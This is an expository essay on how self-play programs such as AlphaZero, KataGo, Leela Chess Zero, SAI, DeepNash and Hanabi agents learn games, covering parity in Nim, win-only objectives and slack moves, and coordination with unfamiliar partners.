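The nim-sum is 1001 in binary, which is 9. If the nim-sum is 0, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win with a move that makes it 0. This works because a move changes exactly one heap, so it always changes whether at least one column has an odd or even number of ones. Any move from a nim-sum of 0 therefore makes it nonzero, and the opponent can always return it to 0. The empty board has a nim-sum of 0, so the player who keeps restoring 0 takes the last counter.

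To bring the nim-sum of this board to 0, a player has to flip one heap's binary digits in the 8s and 1s columns. That turns 9 into 0. It would make any other heap larger (1 would become 8, for example), which the rules don't allow. So the only winning move is to take the whole heap of 9.

A later position from the same game has heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3. Every column has two ones, so the nim-sum is 0 and the player to move is losing. Without the single counter in the first heap, the 1s column would have one 1, the nim-sum would be 1, and the player to move would be winning. Taking one counter from any other heap would also make the position winning for the player to move. The first heap started with one counter, so it holds either one or none. A player who can't see it has no basis for guessing who is winning, because the other four heaps look the same in both cases. In chess or Go, a player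 who can see four fifths of the board can usually make a good guess.

Parity is whether a count is odd or even. It is notoriously hard for neural networks to learn, and the covered heap shows why. Gradient training relies on partial progress improving the network's predictions. If a network learns to recognise three out of ten features of a strong chess position, it already predicts results better than before, so training can build on that. In a parity problem, keeping track of nine digits out of ten may lead to predictions no better than ignoring them all.

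### What self-play learned about Nim

Zhou and Riis built their own version of AlphaZero for Nim and published the work in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) quotes Riis as saying that such programs can become competitive "while missing optimal moves across many positions". Zhou and Riis trained their program separately on boards with five heaps (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9), six heaps (adding 11) and seven heaps (adding 13). It ran 50, 60 and 100 simulations per move, respectively. Its network was an LSTM, which reads its input one item at a time, keeps a running memory, and can in principle compute parity for an input of any length.

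After 500 rounds of training, the value network correctly classified positions as winning or losing 90% of the time with five heaps, just over 60% with six and about 50% with seven. But only 384 of the five-heap game's 3,840 positions are losing for the player to move, because for each arrangement of the first four heaps, exactly one size of the fifth makes the nim-sum 0. A network that labelled every position a win would therefore also score 90%. With seven heaps, the same answer would be right for about 94% of all positions, so a score of 50% is much worse than it sounds, unless the 10,000 test positions included more losing ones than a random draw would.

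With five heaps, the policy network picked the winning move far more often than a random player, but with seven it did hardly any better than random.

Individual positions show the difference between a champion and an expert. At the start of the five-heap game, the network gave a 97.9% probability to taking the heap of 9, the only winning move. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take 7 from the heap of 9, but the network gave a 97.4% probability to taking 8. The game has 3,840 positions, and a computer could find the winning move almost instantly by listing them all. The network's search ran more than 4 million simulations, over a thousand per position, and tried the winning move in only about nine of them.

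With seven heaps, the program wasn't even a champion. It rated nearly all first moves as equally good, and 4 million simulations didn't lead it to a winning one. (Zhou and Riis list three winning first moves, but one of them is wrong. Taking 7 from the heap of 9 leaves a nim-sum of 4, and the right number to take is 3.)

### Is the network to blame, or the training?

Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to find out. In one, they replaced the network with a table that stored a separate entry for every five-heap position, and left the rest of the program unchanged. The table chose moves with about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's. Self-play and search had evidently produced labels good enough to learn from, but the network had failed to use them. This holds only for choosing moves, since the table was no better than the network at predicting who would win.

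In the other experiment, each player could take counters only from their own heaps. Parity no longer matters in this version, and the best strategy is to take a single counter every turn to avoid running out of moves. The network learned this within ten rounds of training. Zhou and Riis see this as evidence that parity was the obstacle. But a player can follow this strategy without looking at the sizes of the heaps, so this version is easier in almost every way, and the comparison shows little about parity in particular.

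Kong, Ram and Yu, in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, found a different bottleneck. One of their games was Chomp, in which two players take turns eating from a rectangular bar of chocolate. A player picks a square and eats it along with everything above it and to its right, and whoever eats the poisoned square in the bottom left corner loses. Like Nim, Chomp has an exact theory in which the winner must keep restoring a certain number to 0. A program trained with AlphaZero's standard method played Chomp well but not perfectly. It played perfectly when the team added the correct moves to the training labels.

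A network can learn a perfect strategy for Chomp if it gets perfect labels. This conflicts with Zhou and Riis less than it seems to, because self-play labels contain many errors. A late blunder can give earlier positions the wrong result. A chess network can average out such errors over many similar positions, but this is harder in Nim, where positions that look similar often have opposite results. Zhou and Riis cite their own earlier experiments, in which a modest share of wrong labels reduced a network's accuracy on parity to the level of guessing. The failure may come from combining noisy labels with a rule that doesn't improve predictions until the network has learned all of it.

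The source of the correct labels matters more for Kissinger's question, because a program trained on correct moves is no longer learning only by trying to win. Kong and colleagues also tested Connect Four, where each player has their own pieces. The standard method again played well but not perfectly, so this shortfall is not limited to games like Nim. Adding correct moves to the labels brought its play close to perfect.

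Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, instead lets the network see the previous position as well as the current one. Suppose a player has just left heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3, with a nim-sum of 0, and the opponent takes one counter from the heap of 3. In binary, 3 is 11 and 2 is 10, so only the last digit of one heap has changed. The player can restore the nim-sum to 0 by changing the last digit of another heap, which here means taking the single counter in the first heap. The player can find this move by comparing the two boards and copying the small change, without adding up whole columns.

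Riis trained networks on a million examples with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. The network given both positions learned to make such replies, while the one given only the current position did badly. In *NIM*, an online demonstration from Queen Mary University of London, the second network stays close to chance throughout training.

Riis acknowledges that this method works only if the earlier position already had a nim-sum of 0, so a player can use it to keep a winning position but not to reach one. His networks also learned from correct answers rather than through self-play. Kong and colleagues gave their self-play program several recent positions, but that alone didn't lead to perfect play.

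Riis also proves that a certain class of simple networks with a fixed number of layers can't compute parity on boards of every size. Ordinary networks fall outside this class, so the proof doesn't explain why the Nim program failed. In the same paper he describes a network that reads the heaps one after another and updates the nim-sum as it goes. The Nim program's LSTM also reads the board in sequence, so the program probably failed because training didn't find the solution, not because such a network can't represent it.

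Another objection is that the Nim program was tiny. It used a single-layer network with 128 units and ran at most 100 simulations per move, compared with AlphaZero's 800. Zhou and Riis say they did not try every design and are not trying to prove that AlphaZero's method can never master Nim. Adding more layers made training less stable, but a far larger program might still do much better on seven heaps.

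### Chess positions that Leela misjudged

Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero on three chess positions to show that the problem also affects large networks. They built one position to work like Nim. On one side of the board, whoever has to move loses, so both players use up spare pawn moves on the other side, and these moves correspond to Nim's counters. Leela's policy network gave a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. Its value network rated the winning move correctly, and the search chose that move after a few simulations.

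In another position, White can sacrifice the queen and checkmate on the next move, a pattern that competent players recognise at once. Leela's network assigned a probability of 60.7% to a different move and 16% to the sacrifice. The search found the checkmate after 15 simulations.

The third example comes from a real game against Stockfish. White could force checkmate in five moves, but Leela's network preferred a rook check, and the search hadn't found the mate after more than a million simulations. Zhou and Riis say that a traditional chess program would find it almost instantly.

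These positions are weak evidence about parity. Only the first involves it, and there the search corrected the network almost immediately. The checkmates resemble the forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected, where the network had already found a solution but its preference for safe moves overrode it. The game against Stockfish is more worrying, because the search normally corrects the network's mistakes. In that position, as in Nim with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the network guided the search too poorly for the search to recover.

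### Do people have the same gaps?

Human players have blind spots too. Zhou and Riis describe human mastery of Nim as a single abstract insight. Charles Bouton had that insight, the nim-sum, and published it in 1901, but most people who know it learned it from a book or another person. Someone who learned Nim only by playing might never discover it. In the study by Schut and colleagues, four of the world's best chess players at first missed three quarters of AlphaZero's moves. Professionals also used KataGo for years without noticing its problem with rings.

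The Go experiments test KataGo more severely than any match tests a person, because researchers can freeze the program and practise against the same copy for millions of games. If they could do this with a particular professional, they might well find a strange strategy that beats that player every time. A human player also learns during a match, while KataGo's parameters stay the same, so it keeps losing to the same trick.

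People can fix such a mistake more easily than KataGo can. Tseng and colleagues point out that people can readily explain to novices how the ring attack works and how to defend against it. A player who understands the explanation can apply it to rings of any size, because it uses ideas the player already has, such as groups and liberties. KataGo needed many thousands of games to learn about one kind of ring and still lost to the next kind. This fits the more generous reading of Kissinger from earlier, that learning "conceptually" means learning with the help of concepts one already has.

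### Using chess knowledge under new conditions

DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, so nothing learned from chess could help with shogi. AlphaZero therefore offers no evidence that knowledge from one game can be reused in another. A fairer test would be to keep the same network and change the game slightly.

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tests a chess network of 270 million parameters on situations unlike those in its training data. The network learned by imitating Stockfish's choice of move in more than 500 million positions, rather than by self-play, and it plays without search. The results therefore show what a network can carry over from ordinary chess, but one that learned by trying to win might do better or worse.

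In chess, a pawn that reaches the far side of the board turns into another piece, so a player can end up with three queens, or with two bishops on squares of the same colour. The team removed all such positions from the training data and tested the network on them. They also tested it on starting positions with the back row of pieces shuffled, and on artificial boards with as many as 15 white knights.

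| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one kind than at the start | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled back row | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights, with several rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

Nobody programmed the rules of chess into this network or stopped it from making illegal moves. It still moved legally in nine out of ten positions with many knights, so it had learned how pieces move in a way that carries over to boards unlike any it had seen.

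The network's judgement of which moves are good carried over less well. The figures in the last column exaggerate the drop for shuffled starting positions, because many first moves there are about equally good and Stockfish's choice is partly arbitrary. Puzzles are a better comparison because they usually have only one good move. The network matched Stockfish in 70.5% of ordinary puzzles and 67.7% of those with unusual sets of pieces, so it coped well with an unfamiliar board when there was a clear solution.

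Whole games are a harder test. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against Stockfish at its five weakest settings. It came third out of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, a variant with a shuffled back row. But against the people and programs on a public chess site, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. The team suggests that Stockfish calculates its moves the same way in both games, whereas people depend on memorised openings, so Chess960 weakens them too.

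The network did worst at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. It came last in its tournament, though it won 31 of 250 games as White and, judging by the paper's table of results, 45 of 250 as Black. (The text gives 76 wins as Black, which is the total for both colours.) It had learned from ordinary chess that capturing pieces is good, and this still helped it as Black. Its input showed that White had no king, but not that Black had to capture everything to win, which a human player would be told before the first move.

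## How does counting only wins shape the way a program plays?

A program with a win objective earns the same +1 for winning a Go game by half a point as for winning it by 50. (Half points come from komi, the bonus White gets for moving second, usually 7.5 points.) Suppose the program must choose between two moves near the end of a game. Move A wins 99% of the time, by half a point, and move B wins 97% of the time, by 20 points.

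With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, A is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and B is worth 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, so the program plays A. A program that maximised its expected score would play B. A gains less than half a point on average, while B gains 0.97 × 20 = 19.4 points from its wins, minus 3% of its average losing margin. A would have the higher expected score only if B's losses averaged more than 630 points, and a Go board has only 361.

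Go players call a move slack if it gives away points for no visible reason. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) note that AlphaGo often played such moves in the endgame and won by small margins, and they attribute this to its win/loss reward. Some slack moves give up points to make the win safer, but others gain nothing. If two moves both win 99.9% of the time, a program that chooses moves only by their chance of winning has no basis for preferring one, even if the other gives away ten points.

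Morandin and colleagues expect that training on the score instead would be unstable, because a single point can decide who wins but barely changes the score.

### When every move looks lost

The same thing happens to a program that is far behind. If it estimates that its moves win 0.3%, 0.4% and 0.5% of the time, the estimates are too close together to guide it, and their errors may be larger than the differences between them.

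The tree search makes this worse. If all the moves have the same average evaluation, only the network's probabilities can guide the search, and Wu points out that the visits end up roughly proportional to those probabilities. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a search of 800 simulations would visit the moves about 480, 240 and 80 times, which only reproduces the network's original probabilities.

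That guess may also be poor because the network was trained on few lost positions. AlphaZero resigned hopeless games during training. KataGo plays them to the end, but once one side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns in a row, it searches less and keeps fewer of the positions for training, down to one in ten.

The best-known example is the fourth game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the only one Lee won. AlphaGo had not anticipated Lee's 78th move, a wedge between its stones in the centre, and answered it badly. It later played several moves that gained nothing and baffled the commentators, and eventually resigned. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said at the time that AlphaGo had estimated its chance of winning at about 70% on move 79 and that the estimate fell sharply around move 87.

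AlphaGo made its decisive mistake while it still rated its position as good, so the win objective doesn't explain that mistake. AlphaGo misjudged the position, much as KataGo misreads rings. The objective may explain the strange moves after the collapse, when all the estimates were low. But search could also be responsible, since a program that looks only a limited distance ahead tends to make pointless threats that delay a bad outcome until it lies beyond the moves the program examines. AlphaGo is not publicly available, so outsiders can't test which mattered more.

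### KataGo's second term

Wu wanted people to be able to use KataGo for analysing their own games and for handicap games. A program that doesn't mind losing points is bad at both. He therefore had KataGo's search maximise the sum of two terms:

u_win(x) = sign(x)

u_score(x) = c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here x is the final score difference, positive if the player wins. The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second term, x₀ is the score that the network predicts for the current position, which KataGo updates at the start of every search, and b is the width of the board, normally 19. Arctan rises steeply near zero and flattens on both sides, and the factor 2/π keeps the result between −1 and 1. The constant c sets the weight of the second term. Wu used 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's main training run and 0.4 after that.

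To apply this to moves A and B, let the predicted score x₀ be 10 points and c be 0.4, and suppose that either move loses by half a point when it loses. (KataGo doesn't treat the margin as exact. It averages over a bell curve around its prediction.)

| Move | Win term | Score term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 99%, by half a point | 0.98 | −0.12 | 0.86 |
| B: 97%, by 20 points | 0.94 | 0.12 | 1.06 |

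KataGo would now play B. With these numbers, it would still play B if that move won only 89% of the time, so the second term can outweigh a moderately lower chance of winning.

The flattening keeps the program from chasing huge scores. Finishing ten points above the prediction adds 0.12, but finishing 100 points above it adds only 0.35. The score term also stays between −0.4 and 0.4, while a win and a loss differ by 2 in the first term, so the program always rates a certain win above a certain loss, whatever the margin.

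### Why doesn't KataGo gamble?

The Korea Times reports that after his match in July 2026, Shin Jin-seo said AI's weakness seems to be that it is "too perfect". He explained that it doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind, whereas human players can make bold or unexpected moves when the situation calls for them.

The caution that Shin Jin-seo noticed seems to be the opposite of what a win objective should produce, so it needs another explanation. If a wild move wins 3% of the time and a solid one 1%, the wild move is better under that objective, no matter how badly it loses in the other games.

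Part of the reason may be that KataGo's search models every opponent as replying the way KataGo would. Suppose a trap would catch one human professional in ten but never KataGo. The search finds the refutation and rates the trap's chance of winning at close to zero, below a quiet move that wins 2% of the time. That rating is right against a copy of KataGo, but against a human professional, playing the quiet move gives up a better chance of winning.

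A program trained against copies of itself can still learn some boldness, because the copies make mistakes too, and they make more of them in complicated positions. Wu writes that in many strategy games, strong players look for complications when they are losing and simple moves when they are winning. He gave KataGo's network a way to combine information from the whole board partly so that it could learn such preferences.

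But KataGo had little practice at catching up from a handicap. In Wu's training run, Black received extra moves at the start of 5% of games, and in 90% of those, KataGo adjusted komi to make the game even. That left White at a disadvantage in about one game in 200. Some other games were lopsided because their komi was drawn at random from a wide range. Both sides were equally strong in all these games, so KataGo never trained against the kind of opponent who normally receives a handicap, one who is weaker and likely to make mistakes.

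The score term offers another explanation. Suppose KataGo expects to lose by 12 points. A solid move wins 1% of the time and otherwise loses by 10 points. A gamble wins 3% of the time and otherwise loses by 40. If either move wins by half a point when it wins, Wu's formula gives the solid move a total of −0.95 and the gamble −1.18. KataGo would play the solid move and turn down a chance of winning three times as high. So its caution may come partly from the fact that winning is not the only thing it maximises. (These are the settings of 2019, and the program that played in Seoul may have used others.)

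### Asking for a bigger win

The SAI project, whose name stands for Sensible Artificial Intelligence, changed the question that the search asks. Morandin and colleagues built SAI from Leela Zero's code and trained it on a small Go board of 9 by 9 lines. Instead of one chance of winning, its network predicts how that chance would change if the player received x extra points:

ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + k + x)))

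The network outputs α, the player's expected lead on the board, and β, which is high when the network's confidence in that lead is high. The number k is komi, which is positive for White and negative for Black. Setting x to 0 gives the ordinary chance of winning.

Suppose α + k is 20 and β is 0.5. The player's chance of winning is then 99.995%. A slack move that loses five points lowers it to 99.945%, a difference too small to matter. Now suppose the player has to win by more than 20 points, so that x is −20. The chance is 50% before the slack move and about 8% after it, so the search will avoid that move.

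SAI trained only on wins and losses, but the team restarted some games from the middle with a new komi that made the position look even. The network learned from many such games how many extra points it takes to turn a loss into a win. A network can therefore learn to count points from wins and losses alone, provided the number of points needed to win varies.

A setting called λ controls how far the search moves towards treating the position as even, and a second setting, μ, fixes the other end of the range of bonus points over which it averages. The team let three strong versions of SAI play a much weaker one. With White, they got these results on average:

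| What the search maximises | Games won | Average winning margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chance of winning | 97.2% | 7.5 points |
| Moderate shift towards an even game, only when ahead | 97.7% | 17.7 points |
| Chance of winning as if every position were even | 80.8% | 31.2 points |

With the moderate setting, the program won by ten more points without winning fewer games, so the points it had been giving away in these games hadn't made its wins any safer. The extreme setting reduced wins, far more so against an equal opponent. Playing Black against themselves, the strong versions won 30% of games in the ordinary way but only 0.5% when they treated every position as even. A program that is behind but evaluates the game as even has no reason to take the risks it needs.

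Morandin and colleagues also compared SAI with Leela Zero by having each play 200 games as White against the same weak version of SAI. Leela Zero won all of its games, and SAI, set to aim for high scores, won 194. Two strong amateurs then judged 20 games from each program without knowing which was which. SAI had won by 16.0 points on average and Leela Zero by 6.3. The judges found no slack moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's games and 11 of Leela Zero's. The two programs had different networks, so the comparison between SAI's settings is better evidence that the objective causes the difference.

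Slack play can also hide how strong a program is. When SAI chose moves by its ordinary chance of winning, it beat Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of professional strength, by only 2.5 points in an even game. Its own evaluations suggest that it played slack moves from move 20 onwards. It later beat him despite giving him a six-point head start.

One of SAI's experiments casts some doubt on Shin Jin-seo's criticism. Three strong versions gave a weak one two extra stones, a huge handicap on a small board, though a komi of 6.5 softened it. Two of the three won less than 5% of these games. With λ set to 0.5, which made them overestimate their position, they won 12.0% and 22.5%. The setting was meant to make them play solidly until the weaker side made a mistake. The third version had done better to begin with and didn't improve, and results with smaller handicaps were mixed. Still, a program that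 gives stones to a weaker player, roughly as KataGo did, may sometimes do better by waiting than by gambling.

### Won chess games that don't end

Chess has no score, but a program can waste moves the way a Go program wastes points, because a win in 80 moves counts as much as a win in three.

Users of the computer chess forum TalkChess complained about Leela Chess Zero's endgames in a thread called *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*. One user reported that it outplayed Stockfish in the middlegame but then gave away pieces for nothing in won endgames. According to this user, it played properly only when the 50-move rule was about to apply, which allows a player to claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. This is one user's impression of one version, but it fits the objective of counting only wins well. Giving away a piece doesn't matter while the win is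 safe, and the program's estimate of its chance of winning first drops when the draw approaches.

Another user in the same thread pointed out that a version of the chess program Komodo was also slow to finish won endgames. It used the same general type of search as Leela, and its developers reportedly attributed the problem to that search combined with stored tables of solved endgames. So the type of search may be part of the cause, since a search that averages the evaluations of the positions it visits doesn't inherently favor the shortest win.

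Leela's developers responded by adding another output to the network. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque et al., 2021) describes it as a prediction of how many more moves the game will last, counting each player's moves separately. The search can use this to prefer a quick win to a slow one when both look equally certain. Like KataGo's score term, it adds a tiebreaker to the objective.

### The same indecision without self-play

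If self-play or tree search caused the dawdling, a network that used neither shouldn't dawdle. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained such a network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took positions from 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. It plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning and doesn't search, yet it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the chess site Lichess.

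Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network on Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning, but their labels didn't distinguish fast checkmates from slow ones. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of an estimate, and they recorded all of these as 100%. They also sorted the estimates into 128 equal ranges, so everything above about 99.2% received the same label. In one game, a smaller version of the network could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five.

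Two extra moves would do no harm if the network stuck to its plan. But it chooses each move from the current position alone, with no record of its earlier moves, so it may keep switching between winning plans. Each extra move is another chance for a mistake, and the network sometimes drew or even lost games it had been certain to win.

The network's rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that people resign hopeless games while programs play on, so the network has to finish them. As a remedy, they let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever the network rated all five above 99% and Stockfish agreed.

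*Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) reports the same weakness in SOLIS, another chess program that plays without this kind of search. SOLIS can't distinguish a checkmate in one move from a checkmate in 20, since both count as a certain win, and it occasionally lets its opponent escape.

So neither self-play nor tree search can be the whole explanation. These programs learned in different ways, but all of them judge moves by a number that can't go any higher once the win is certain. Stockfish, which supplied the estimates, doesn't have this problem because it also tracks how far away checkmate is.

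### Rewarding players for being different

A pure win objective also gives a program no reason to explore a second good way of playing once it has found one. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, changed this by training a team of ten AlphaZero players to play chess differently from one another. All ten share one network, which receives the player's number as an extra input. Nine of them maximise

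r = (1 − λ) · r_d + λ · r_e

where r_e is the usual reward for the result and r_d is a reward for being different. (This λ has nothing to do with SAI's.) For each player, the team records how often each piece stands on each square. A player earns r_d for reaching positions that are typical of its own games and unusual in those of the most similar teammate. The reward shrinks to zero as the two players reach a chosen distance from each other, and becomes negative beyond it. Without this limit, players might become very different but bad at chess. The remaining player, number 0, receives only the reward for winning.

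The players developed different styles. For example, one tended to put its bishop on the long diagonal in front of its castled king, and another castled later than the rest. Across 3,233 opening positions, the team chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when it searched as much as it had in training.

Zahavy and colleagues tested the team on puzzles that computers find hard, including some inspired by the physicist Roger Penrose. In one position he devised, one side has far more pieces, but people can easily see that a locked wall of pawns makes the game a draw. Each player proposed a move, and a simple rule based on their searches chose one. On a set of about 200 puzzles collected by computer chess fans, the team solved about 9% more than player 0 alone. On the four other sets, the change was between roughly −1% and 2%. Giving player 0 several attempts helped less than using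 several different players, so the benefit didn't come only from extra search.

Another experiment shows how much training positions matter. Ordinary AlphaZero, in a smaller training run, solved 3.64% of the Penrose set. When the researchers let it start some of its self-play games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions, it solved 96.23%. It still learned only from wins, draws and losses, so it had failed before largely because positions like these hardly ever came up in its games. The win objective was good enough once they did. But the improvement didn't carry over well to new kinds of position. After training on one Penrose position, AlphaZero solved only 11.76% of the tests based on another.

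The team was also stronger in ordinary play. Zahavy and colleagues matched it against AlphaZero from 74 openings that gave one side a large advantage:

| Player | Win rate | Elo advantage over AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Player 0 alone | 54.25% | 29.6 |
| A player chosen for each opening | 57.18% | 50.3 |

The best single player was number 0, the only one never rewarded for being different. Zahavy and colleagues think it benefited from more varied training games and opponents. The 50-point advantage calls for caution because the team picked a player for each opening based on how all ten had done in hundreds of other games from it. This shows that different players are good at different openings, but not that the team could have known whom to choose without those games.

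### Objective, search or opponent?

SAI could stop playing slack moves without further training, when only the quantity that its search maximised was changed. This is the clearest evidence about what causes them. The network already contained information about which moves lost points, but the search did not need it to maximise the ordinary win estimate. Slack play therefore comes from the objective, as does a lack of urgency in won chess games, although the type of search can make both worse.

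Erratic play in lost positions probably comes from a combination of the objective, the search and a lack of practice. The win objective is a less likely cause of KataGo's refusal to gamble, because it rewards any risk that improves the chance of winning. More likely causes are an opponent that never falls for tricks and a score term that penalises heavy defeats. The range of ideas a program tries depends on its reward and on the positions and opponents it meets.

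Kissinger's claim about a single purpose accurately describes AlphaGo's training, which rewarded only winning and so led the program to play slack moves. The claim no longer holds for KataGo, whose programmer used a few lines of mathematics to give it a second thing to maximise.

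## Does the method still work when players must cooperate or the score is only a stand-in?

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Self-play suits such games because of a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let x and y be the two players' strategies, which may include random choices, and let u(x, y) be the first player's average result. The minimax theorem says that in every finite game of this kind

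max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = v

The left side is the highest average the first player can guarantee against an opponent who knows their strategy. The right side is the lowest average the second player can hold the first to, even if the first player knows the second's strategy. Both sides equal the same number, v, which game theorists call the value of the game.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they don't. If the first player shows heads 60% of the time, an opponent who knows this will always show tails, and the first player averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the first player shows heads half the time, the average is 0 whatever the opponent does, so the value of the game is 0.

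A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows one half of an equilibrium gets at least the game's value on average against any opponent. So a program that reached an equilibrium by playing itself would not need to know anything about its next opponent. Its strategy would keep it from losing on average in a balanced game, but would not guarantee large wins. For example, a matching pennies player who chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability only breaks even against someone who always shows heads.

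### What training actually reaches

The guarantee applies only to an equilibrium, and a trained program may be far from one, as KataGo's losses to rings of stones show. A clearer example comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which players give secret orders to armies and fleets on a map of Europe, then reveal them all at once. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA on a two-player version, using self-play and no human games. They proved that an idealised form of their method, with an exact table instead of neural networks, converges to an equilibrium.

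DORA was superhuman but far from unbeatable. It scored 78% against top human players, after a correction for luck. The researchers then froze DORA and trained other programs only to beat it. The best of these won 90.5% of its games, or 85.8% when DORA spent extra computation looking for moves. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that beating a fixed opponent is easier than becoming hard to beat, because the attacker doesn't have to keep its own play unpredictable.

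### Hidden pieces

The theorem still holds when information is hidden, but an equilibrium is harder to find. In Stratego, for example, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, in any of more than 10^33 ways, and tries to capture the enemy flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until the piece fights. A player can bluff by advancing a weak piece boldly, but this works only if the player sometimes advances strong pieces in the same way. The value of a move therefore depends on what the player would have done with other pieces.

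Simple self-play tends to go in circles in such games. If one player of matching pennies shows heads too often, the other learns to exploit this, the first adjusts, and so on. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, dampened the cycle by changing the reward:

r − η log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + η log(π′(b) / π′_ref(b))

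Here r is the ordinary reward, a is the player's move and b is the opponent's. The policies π and π′ give the probabilities of those moves, and π_ref and π′_ref are reference policies. A player loses reward for choosing a move more often than its reference policy does, and the opponent gains the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum. The constant η scales this penalty.

The changed game has a single stable solution, which becomes the reference for the next round. In matching pennies, the initial references showed heads 99.9% of the time, and the first round ended with one player showing heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. Repeated rounds provably lead to the original game's equilibrium, which in matching pennies is for each player to show heads half the time.

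The program DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online Stratego site, and reached third place in the site's all-time ranking. Nobody knows how close its strategy is to an equilibrium, because measuring that would require finding the best possible counter-strategy, which no computer can do in a game as large as Stratego.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe Ataraxos in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. It again started from random play and learned through self-play, with a penalty that the researchers weakened over time. They also trained a network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples many possible arrangements, plays candidate moves forward in each, and averages the predicted results. Training took 163 million games and cost a few thousand dollars, about a five-hundredth of DeepNash's computing cost.

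Ataraxos then played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer could study its play between games, while Ataraxos stayed the same. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. These results show that Ataraxos is stronger than the best human players, but playing 20 games is a much weaker test for hidden weaknesses than training attackers against it, as was done with KataGo and DORA.

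A reward based only on winning or losing can also be enough. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used one to train a program for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

### When the other player is a partner

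A program scores higher when its opponent makes a mistake, but lower when its partner does. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the program plans for the opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the opponent errs. In the cooperative game, it expects its partner to help it reach 8 points, but the partner errs and both get 1.

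Cooperation can also fail when neither partner makes a mistake. Suppose two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two copies of a program that train together will settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. A separately trained pair will probably settle on a different one. If each program picks among the nine at random, strangers average only 1/9, about 0.11. They would do better to choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

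Every matching pair of choices in this game is an equilibrium, but two players who follow different equilibria gain nothing. The minimax theorem's protection against unfamiliar players therefore doesn't apply here.

The lever game comes from Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, who studied the same problem in the card game Hanabi. Players see everyone's cards except their own and work together to play cards of five colours in order, for at most 25 points. Hints are scarce, so teams develop conventions about what a hint means beyond its literal content. One trained program used a hint about the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but a separately trained partner took it as an instruction to play the second card.

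Self-play chooses the pair of policies that maximises the score J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises the average score over random relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged:

E_φ [J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours, so a program can't rely on a private meaning for blue. Hu and colleagues trained 12 programs with each method, using several network designs, and compared their average scores with themselves and with each other:

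| Training method | With itself | With separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods look almost identical if programs play only with themselves. With strangers, the first loses nine tenths of its score.

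Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best other-play program and one with a self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. Unlike some self-play programs, this one had scored well with programs that differed from it only in their random starting point, averaging 20.99. Scoring well with other programs therefore does not prove that a program will score well with people. The 15.75 is also a modest result, since an earlier program written by hand for human partners averaged about 15.

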